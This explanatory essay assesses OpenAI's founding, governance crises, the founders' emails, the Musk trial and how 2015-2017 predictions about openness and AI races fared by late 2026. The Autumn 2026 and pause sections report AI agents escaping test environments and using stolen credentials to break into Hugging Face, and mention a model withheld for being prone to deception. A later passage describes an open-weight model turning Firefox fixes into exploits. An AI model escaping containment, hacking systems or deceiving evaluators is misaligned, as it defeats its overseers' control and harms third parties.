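Someone else in the discussion, who had been in the AI-risk scene when OpenAI began, defended the founders' honesty. This person wrote that it seemed "kind of crazy" in 2015 to expect any profit from AI, and that the founders really had meant to run a charity. By this account, they asked AI-risk donors for money to buy computing power and turned to investors only when that failed. But the same person recalled that the most careful thinkers had opposed founding OpenAI. Little of that opposition appeared in public at the time.

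In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and legal scholars wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, asking them to keep the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI conceded this in May. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, kept up the pressure in June with the "OpenAI Files", a large collection of documents and complaints about how the company was run.

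Much of that collection concerns Altman personally. It reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, told the board they did not want him to lead OpenAI to AGI, that senior staff at his first startup complained about him and twice tried to have him removed, and that he owned OpenAI's startup fund without disclosing it. By the groups' count, eight of OpenAI's eleven founders and more than half of its safety staff had left. These charges are serious, but critics compiled the list to stop a restructuring, so it leaves out whatever Altman did well. Few of the charges bear on whether anyone should have founded OpenAI. The compilers assumed that its original mission was worth having and wanted the company to honour it.

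OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history. Under the old profit caps, the nonprofit would have received nearly everything if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI hoped. It now gets about a quarter, with a right to more shares if the price rises enough. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes very successful but falls short of that hope.

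The result complicates the argument that the founding design failed. The founders had made OpenAI a charity, which gave two state officials the standing to block the conversion. The officials used it to require that the company's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety, and that a committee of the nonprofit be able to halt the release of a model. Nobody outside Google had comparable power over DeepMind. The legal form chosen in 2015 therefore did some good ten years later, although the board needed the state's help to benefit from it.

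How much good these powers do depends on who uses them. At first all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's website listed curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes reducing AI's risks, among its first priorities.

### Autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

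OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

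Forlini (2026) gives more detail in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its technical staff never acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the firings to METR.

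Neither account is complete enough to settle who is right. If the researchers are right, the case is important because outside inspection was one of the remedies critics had proposed after the board failed. If OpenAI is right, it is an ordinary dispute about confidential information at an unusually tense time.

David Robinson resigned at about the same time, after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. He called the company's culture broken in an NPR interview, Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). He had written in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this method makes failures inevitable and that the stakes grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI answered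 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

That reply doesn't fully answer Robinson's objection. He accepted that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each failure, but doubted that it could safely keep learning this way. Alexander had earlier raised the same worry, that some faults appear only when an AI is powerful enough to do great harm.

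Some evidence favours OpenAI. In late September it scrapped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit for this and for pausing work on other models, but objected that a private company should not be making such decisions at all. Cancelling a valuable product shows that OpenAI is not always controlled by its investors. But the company restrained itself, with Altman publicly in favour of slowing down, so the decision doesn't show that the nonprofit could have forced it on an unwilling chief executive.

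Christiano evidently thinks the nonprofit's board, which he joined in September, can still achieve something. Its safety committee has the final say on releasing new models, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

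### The design, the money or the people?

Critics who say the founding design failed must account for the changes OpenAI had made to it before the crisis. The laboratory had donors but no investors in 2015, whereas by 2023 its staff had shares to sell and Microsoft had billions of dollars to protect. A defender of the founding could argue that the original charity was sound and that the founders' mistake came in 2019, when they attached a company to it.

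This explains a good deal, including the threat to take away Kokotajlo's shares. But a charity also depends on its employees, and Google could have hired them away at any time by paying more than a charity could. If a leading laboratory was bound to need investors, the trouble goes back to the founders' aim of leading the field, though hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw how much that would cost.

Other critics mostly blame particular people. If Altman misled the board, as the directors said, the structure might have worked under a more candid chief executive. Alternatively, more experienced directors might have documented their case, lined up a successor and won. Both explanations are plausible. But a board has the power to dismiss a chief executive in case he turns out to be the wrong person, and that safeguard adds little if it works only when he is trustworthy.

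Anthropic offers a rough test of whether OpenAI's problems came from its leaders and structure. It has different leaders, and from early on it planned to take investors' money with oversight from a trust that elects directors. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to AFP's *‘They're playing with our lives’* (2026). One man's judgement can't prove much, and the two cases aren't independent because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Still, since similar complaints arose under a different chief executive and structure, competition looks like a larger part of the cause than Altman's character or the details of OpenAI's bylaws.

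The governance failures best support a limited criticism of the 2015 plan, that a nonprofit could not stay at the front of AI research and remain independent of the people who funded and did the research. It doesn't follow that the world would have been safer without OpenAI, because the available alternative was a Google laboratory with no outside board.

### Whom the critics blame

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Hoffman condemned the founding before these events, and their objections did not depend on the board. Hoffman would presumably have feared a race between two leading laboratories even if the directors had removed Altman without losing any engineers.

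The people who left OpenAI mostly blame what it did later. Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do alignment research. Kokotajlo lost his trust in the leadership gradually. Robinson complains about the sprint from launch to launch. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 said they were writing to defend an open culture that the company "has prized in the past", which is nearly the opposite of regretting its creation. But people who thought that founding OpenAI was a disaster were unlikely to take a job there, so former employees are a skewed sample. Toner and McCauley come closer to blaming OpenAI's design, but they object to letting any AI company govern itself, and would presumably say the same of DeepMind.

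Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, also spreads the blame widely. His open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), was addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that he had played down the danger for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He wrote that the heads of the leading companies face real constraints from shareholders, profit and the race, and that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He rejected each American company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology morally. Musk had given much the same reason for starting a rival to Google.

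Bengio was appealing to employees' ability to quit, which had defeated the board in 2023. This may be less effective for him, because nearly the whole staff threatened to leave in support of Altman, while Bengio was addressing people who put safety first. If only they leave, the companies keep most of their researchers and lose their internal critics. Bengio conceded that those who stay have access to far more information and resources than the public does.

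Bengio offered them an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory he had founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It answers to no shareholders, and OpenAI's founders had once promised recruits much the same independence. Bengio says LawZero is in a separate race, to prevent a loss of control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he has a plan to secure billions more.

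## 2024 to 2026: the founders' emails, the Musk trial and how critics read them

Outsiders had little evidence of what OpenAI's founders privately thought about the danger of openness until 2024, when Musk sued OpenAI and the founders' emails began to come out.

### How the emails became public

OpenAI (2024) published the first several emails on 5 March 2024 to show that Musk had known it would need investors and would not always share its science. More emails came out in court documents, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong collected them in a post that November. *In the beginning* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, quoted his collection on 16 November. OpenAI published another batch in December. The 2026 trial added more exhibits, which The Tech Emails Files lists online.

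The text is reliable, because Habryka checked every email against the originals after an AI transcribed them. He reported in the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives* that the AI had corrected one typo and left out one email. The bigger problem is that lawyers on each side chose messages that would help them win, and many passages are blacked out. The trial revealed at least one of those passages. In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name was hidden in the earlier copy, and the trial exhibit shows that he meant Demis Hassabis.

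### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would receive startup-like pay.

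He gave no reasons for thinking that AI was unstoppable. Even if he was right, it didn't follow that he should start another laboratory, since he could also have tried to slow the technology down or make Google's laboratory safer. He promised to support regulation, but in June he suggested holding back a letter calling for it until the laboratory was under way, when he thought more people would be willing to support it. Richard Ngo later called this kind of reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope".

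In the June email, also in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman described his plan six months before the launch. The mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which he called the distributed future "that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases, and there would be an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

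So the founders never privately planned to publish everything, despite what Altman told Steven Levy that December. They also planned to reach AGI first and share it afterwards. Until then, one laboratory would hold the kind of power they thought nobody should have, and everyone else would have to trust five people to share it.

The emails also show how the founders wrote the announcement. Greg Brockman thought the message most needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening that morning, and both drafts promise to spread AI "as broadly as possible". Neither contains the word "safely", which appears in the launch-day text, so somebody probably added it shortly before the launch. If so, its later disappearance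 restored the founders' own wording and is weaker evidence of a retreat than it seemed.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk pressed for a figure of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else, together roughly 13% of the sum announced.

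### What Sutskever was answering

On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out wrote to congratulate Musk on landing a rocket. The sender had seen Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews, warned that this approach was no "panacea" and might make the world less safe, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The email linked to a blog post that made some of the points well. The website's name is missing from the compilation, but the rest of the address, "2015/12/17/should-ai-be-open", matches the title and date of Alexander's essay.

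Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later in a message beginning "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario", and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes after that. Sutskever was therefore almost certainly answering Alexander.

Many people have read Sutskever's email without knowing that he was summarising someone else's argument. Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog the day after OpenAI released it, but left out the opening words about "the article", so the quotation looks like Sutskever's own forecast of a hard takeoff. Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

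He did accept the conclusion, writing that as AI got closer it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The table compares his reasoning with Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper of the same year.

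| | Alexander | Sutskever | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| When openness is dangerous | In a hard takeoff, especially if AI is hard to control | In a hard takeoff, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI | Late in the race, when it brings rivals close to the leader |
| Who causes the disaster | The most careless group that can run the AI | Someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware | Any close rival that is less careful than the leader |
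| Why publish anyway | To prevent a monopoly, which he thought the lesser danger | To recruit researchers | To spread the benefits early, attract researchers and make monopoly less likely |
| What a laboratory should do | Find a way to decide which results to hold back | Publish now, publish less later, and share the benefits | Share safety work and goals, and perhaps stop publishing code in time |

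Sutskever and Bostrom arrived at nearly the same policy, but Bostrom saw a drawback that Sutskever didn't mention: if a laboratory can stop being open, its openness doesn't guarantee anyone a share in advanced AI.

Sutskever also replaced Alexander's careless builder with an unscrupulous one. People at a laboratory who think they mean well can worry about unscrupulous builders without worrying about themselves, but Alexander's argument applied to anyone in a hurry, as OpenAI expected to be.

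The mention of hardware improves on the essay, since few people would have the hardware to run a stolen design. But seven weeks later Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked "key ideas", and that big computing clusters were less important. If ideas were missing, publishing them would help competitors most, as Bostrom's footnote about lone researchers shows. By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind and was telling Musk that what mattered was the size and speed of experiments.

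He didn't say how OpenAI would know when to stop publishing, an awkward omission in an answer to an essay about hard takeoff, where there may be very little warning. In July 2017 he predicted that within about four years a laboratory with the right algorithm would have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. Such a laboratory would have to stop publishing well in advance, and it might not have the evidence to know when.

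### Who would control it

The emails show that the founders' fear of DeepMind was intense. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and told Musk it was "planning to go to war over this". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and blamed its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman had hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation toward humanity winning, whoever built AI. The emails support Yudkowsky's complaint that the launch damaged relations between the laboratories, though they don't show that DeepMind had been cooperating with anyone before the launch.

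By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed far more money, and they began to discuss a for-profit company with Musk. Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, including the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip. This differed sharply from the 2015 hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check.

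Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to about 16 people, four of whom he would appoint. Sutskever and Brockman didn't trust this, and on 20 September they wrote that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the talks ended.

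The email is the best evidence that at least some of the founders meant what they said about concentrated power, because they risked losing their largest donor over it. Nearly two years after the launch, its authors also made the embarrassing admission that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

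In one message, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. The account is second-hand, but it is rare evidence of how Open Philanthropy used its board seat in private. It fits Dustin Moskovitz's view that Open Philanthropy helped to delay the for-profit company, although the quarrel with Musk probably delayed it more.

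In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, gave Musk a different argument against openness. He thought OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If it kept publishing anyway, it might be "making things worse", because Google, the company OpenAI was founded to oppose, could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale.

Brockman told Musk the same day that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race, and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". This was about ten weeks before OpenAI published its Charter, so the Charter's promise to help a careful rival was probably more than public relations. But he also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and in messages like this one it is hard to separate the principle from its usefulness.

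### What critics made of it

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the founders had thought seriously about the risks. One inferred from the lack of recorded discussion that everyone had been "flying by the seat of their pants". Another thought this was overstated, since Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

The emails show that the founders at least understood the objection to openness. Within three weeks of the launch, Sutskever had summarised it fairly and agreed that it would eventually apply. This counts against Alexander's hope that they had made a simple mistake. His fear that they were desperate fits the emails better, though the emails suggest they used openness mainly to recruit people so they could catch up.

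TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* went further and concluded that OpenAI's openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". OpenAI had made the recruitment motive easier to miss, because the main text of its March 2024 post cuts off its quotation from Sutskever just before he mentions recruitment. TheWrap's reading is partly right. Sutskever gives recruitment as his only reason for sharing the science, and Musk had said the launch text was meant to attract talent. But three sentences written in under an hour don't fully explain anyone's motives. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a *Wired* fact-checker that OpenAI might hold back "a potentially dangerous technology" and would always give away the benefits of its research. The founders were evidently willing to say this publicly, and some of their researchers already had. It is fair to complain that their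 promises were inconsistent, but they didn't keep the whole policy secret.

A later email shows that Altman also saw open releases as a way to hinder competitors. On 1 October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the trial exhibit that Willison (2026) quotes. The email is evidence about the company in 2022, long after the founders had quarrelled and Musk had left.

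Several readers blamed the founding on fear. One argued that OpenAI wouldn't have launched without Musk, who supported it because he was afraid of Larry Page, and that slightly clearer thinking and better communication between the two men might have prevented the race. Another thought Page was interchangeable, because people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important job better than anyone else, so they seldom consider joining someone else's project. The emails don't settle this. Altman named Google in his first message about the laboratory, which suggests that Musk wasn't the only one who was afraid. But Musk's feelings about Google were well known, so Altman might have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

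The harshest critic was a reader who thought people should accept that AI will come but refuse to hasten it. This reader thought the founders had made things much worse by trying something cleverer, joining the arms race in order to steer it. The emails strengthen one part of this old objection to starting another AI lab, because they show that the founders knew they were entering a race, though they can't show what would have happened without OpenAI.

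The charitable readings are mostly about character. The reader who blamed poor communication also thought that everyone involved seriously wanted a good outcome for humanity, and that their motives, like most people's, were partly noble and partly selfish. Sutskever impressed others because he seemed to believe in the original mission. These judgements seem reasonable, but people with good motives can still make a disastrous plan.

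### Three weeks in Oakland

Musk's lawsuit went to a three-week trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He asked for damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come without conditions, and that any harm he alleged had happened too long ago for him to sue.

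On 18 May nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors considered only the time limit and did not rule on Musk's allegations, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

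Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026. His chances look poor. The law professor Shubha Ghosh says in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, because the time limit is usually a clear rule.

Musk's case had little in common with the AI-risk community's criticism of the founding. He testified that the "open" in OpenAI stood for open source, and complained that the company had stopped releasing its work. Alexander, by contrast, had hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would withhold anything dangerous. Musk's testimony is also hard to reconcile with his "Yup" to Sutskever and his April 2018 reply of "Sounds fine" to a draft of the Charter that said OpenAI expected to publish less. He might have meant only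 that some secrecy would be sensible late in AI development, but he raised no objection either time.

He also told the court that he would have created an open-source nonprofit "with or without" Altman and Brockman (Robertson 2026, *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own*). If that is true, a rival to DeepMind was likely even without Altman's email, and critics who blame Musk personally have a stronger case. But he had a reason to say it, since he was suing over who had betrayed whose idea, and it is doubtful that he could have recruited Sutskever and the others alone.

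### Musk on what he had started

Two months after losing the case, Musk conceded the critics' main point about speed. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), published in July, he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He said Anthropic had later split off from OpenAI and was now the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, but this wasn't really his intention.

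Some reports changed his meaning. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) opens by saying that his effort to stop one company from dominating AI may have had the opposite effect. In the interview, he said only that it had sped up AI. By his account, there are more leading developers now than in 2015, so in that respect the plan worked.

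The remark matters because it comes from the founding's largest funder, and because he counted Anthropic among the founding's consequences, as some critics do. But he is no better placed than anyone else to know how fast AI would have progressed without OpenAI. He also withdrew most of the concession by saying that "all roads lead to acceleration", which defenders of the founding have argued since 2017. He said one could be sad about this or "join the club". He had done the latter in 2023 by starting xAI, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests".

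## The early predictions compared with the record to 2026

Nobody can test Musk's remark that he accelerated AI, because nobody can rerun the last decade without OpenAI. Some predictions from 2015 to 2017 are easier to check. Few came with a date or a probability, and Bostrom mostly wrote about the possible effects of openness, so the verdicts below are about whether events went the way each writer expected. "Undecidable" means that the answer depends on what would have happened without OpenAI.

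| Prediction | Who made it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication lets less careful developers catch up | Alexander, Bostrom | Borne out | Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by months, and users can remove their safeguards |
| The most careless person sets the pace | Alexander | Not borne out | A few companies with enormous computing power set it |
| A laboratory that starts open will close | Bostrom, as an option | Borne out | OpenAI keeps its best models to itself, though it released a weaker one in 2025 |
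| A close race removes the option to pause | Bostrom | Not borne out so far | OpenAI has paused training on its own, but nobody has tried a pause of many months |
| A second leading laboratory makes the first less careful | Hoffman | Undecidable | Nobody knows how careful DeepMind would have been without a rival |
| OpenAI draws money and talent away from the control problem | Hoffman | Undecidable | The field has grown, but might have grown more or less without OpenAI |
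| Takeoff will be abrupt | Alexander, Yudkowsky | Not borne out so far | Progress has been fast, but it has taken years and shown no sudden jump |
| A monopoly on AI is very unlikely | Christiano | Borne out so far | Several companies have models of similar strength |

### Catching up

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) counts the days between each such model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer released it on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, was 175 days behind.

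Other measurements give similar or longer gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average gap was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This suggests that some developers tune their models to well-known tests, so the shorter figures probably understate the gap a little. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

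Even ten months is much less than the years of testing Alexander expected a careful developer to need. But he and Bostrom worried about less careful developers, and a developer can't be careful on behalf of everyone who downloads its model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails. It also reports that a British government institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking and other cyber skills.

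An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 shows how an attacker could use those skills. The developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the hole it closes. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. This result is closer to Levy's worry about Dr. Evil than to Alexander's about an AI that nobody controls, but it shows that open release can give many people a dangerous ability.

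It is less clear how much followers need published research. The leading companies keep their best models secret, yet others catch up within months. Companies can hire one another's staff or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Goertzel predicted in 2016 that secrets would leak from any project that took years. He was right that secrecy wouldn't hold competitors back for long, although a lead of a few months may still be worth having.

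Open-weight developers also publish less than OpenAI's founders promised Levy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data. Someone who downloads one of these models can run and adapt it, but can't easily repeat the work that produced it.

### OpenAI closes, then opens a little

Bostrom had suggested that a laboratory could publish its work at first and stop later, and Sutskever privately expected OpenAI to do this. OpenAI broadly did so, although it began withholding models years before anyone was close to superintelligence. Commercial pressure probably influenced that decision as much as safety concerns did.

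On 5 August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course by releasing gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It scored about 141 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. That was slightly lower than the score of a small closed model OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.

The open model also gave competitors little they didn't already have. Less than two weeks earlier, Alibaba had released the weights of a model that scored about 146. These scores have wide margins of error, but they suggest the release was neither a return to the founders' plan nor a serious addition to the danger. Altman had suggested in 2022 that a release of this kind could make it harder for new rivals to raise money. It is unknown whether that was still his reason in 2025.

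So a laboratory can close and then reopen without giving up much. OpenAI chose when to release a model and how good it would be, which supports Bostrom's point that reversible openness does not guarantee a share in advanced AI.

### The option to pause

By 2026 the race was about as close as Bostrom had feared. In Epoch AI's ratings from that spring, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159, and their margins of error overlapped.

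In Bostrom's example, a team needs six months to make a finished AI safe. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. If the leader had paused for six months from that date and everyone else had continued at the same speed, the best open-weight developer would have been about three months ahead of it by the end of the pause. Closed competitors would have overtaken it much sooner. The outcome could be better for the leader if followers depend heavily on distillation, because they would have nothing new from it to copy.

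In July 2026, senior employees of several AI laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who had fallen out over the founding of OpenAI, all supported the idea that day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

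Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued them. They argued that an agreement to slow down broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

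The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, the laboratories cannot legally agree to pause together, even though each would lose much less that way than by pausing alone and giving up its lead. Bostrom had not discussed this obstacle in his paper. He had worried that a larger number of competitors would find it harder to agree. The four laboratories quickly agreed in principle, which is much easier than keeping to a slower pace, but the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models were not among them.

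Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. OpenAI did so at least briefly. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI had also put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety.

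The prediction has not been borne out so far, because a laboratory in a close race stopped work without waiting for its rivals. But stopping to fix a security failure is a smaller sacrifice than the six months of extra work in Bostrom's example, and he was most concerned about the last stage before superintelligence. Competition has made a long pause harder, and only an attempt would show whether a long pause is still possible.

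### The two verdicts that need a world without OpenAI

Hoffman predicted that a credible rival would make DeepMind more dangerous. DeepMind now has several such rivals, and Hassabis says he would like to go more slowly. That fits Hoffman's view, but it would also fit if Google had pushed DeepMind to hurry for commercial reasons. To judge the prediction, one would need to know how DeepMind would have behaved without OpenAI, and whether some other company would have become its rival instead.

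His prediction about money and talent has the same problem. When he wrote in 2017, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley research centre combined.

Some figures suggest the field has grown since then. Soares counted fewer than five people in the world working full-time on alignment in mid-2014, while Hilton counted about 30 at OpenAI alone in 2022. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit laboratory, over six times the grant Hoffman objected to.

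These figures measure different things, and even a complete total for 2026 wouldn't show whether Hoffman was right. He could be right if the field would have grown faster without OpenAI, or if many of those 30 people would have done more useful work elsewhere. But he could be wrong if OpenAI's success persuaded people to take the control problem seriously. For example, governments funded LawZero, and they might never have paid for such work if AI had remained obscure.

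Hoffman's guess that the research at OpenAI and DeepMind was not on the path to superintelligence has become less plausible. One commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* went further, saying that machine-learning research was not "general" at all because each model worked only on the task it was made for. By 2026 the same line of research had produced general-purpose systems that did much of the work at AI companies. Learning to control such systems looks less like a distraction than it did in 2017, though researchers still disagree about whether current methods will work on a superintelligence.

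### How abrupt is the takeoff?

In Alexander's hard-takeoff scenario, a toy AI took a month to go from the intelligence of a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. AI has instead improved over years, in public view. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is very fast for a technology, but 48 times as long as the month in Alexander's scenario.

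Epoch AI's ratings show no sudden jump between OpenAI's main models either. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. The scores rose about 0.8 points a month before August 2025 and nearly one point a month after, a small difference given the wide margins of error.

Alexander could reasonably reply that a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in power. On his scale of animal intelligence, *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, was only a tenth of a point below modern humans, who now protect lions by law. A steady rise on an index may hide a similar jump, because nobody knows which point on the scale matters.

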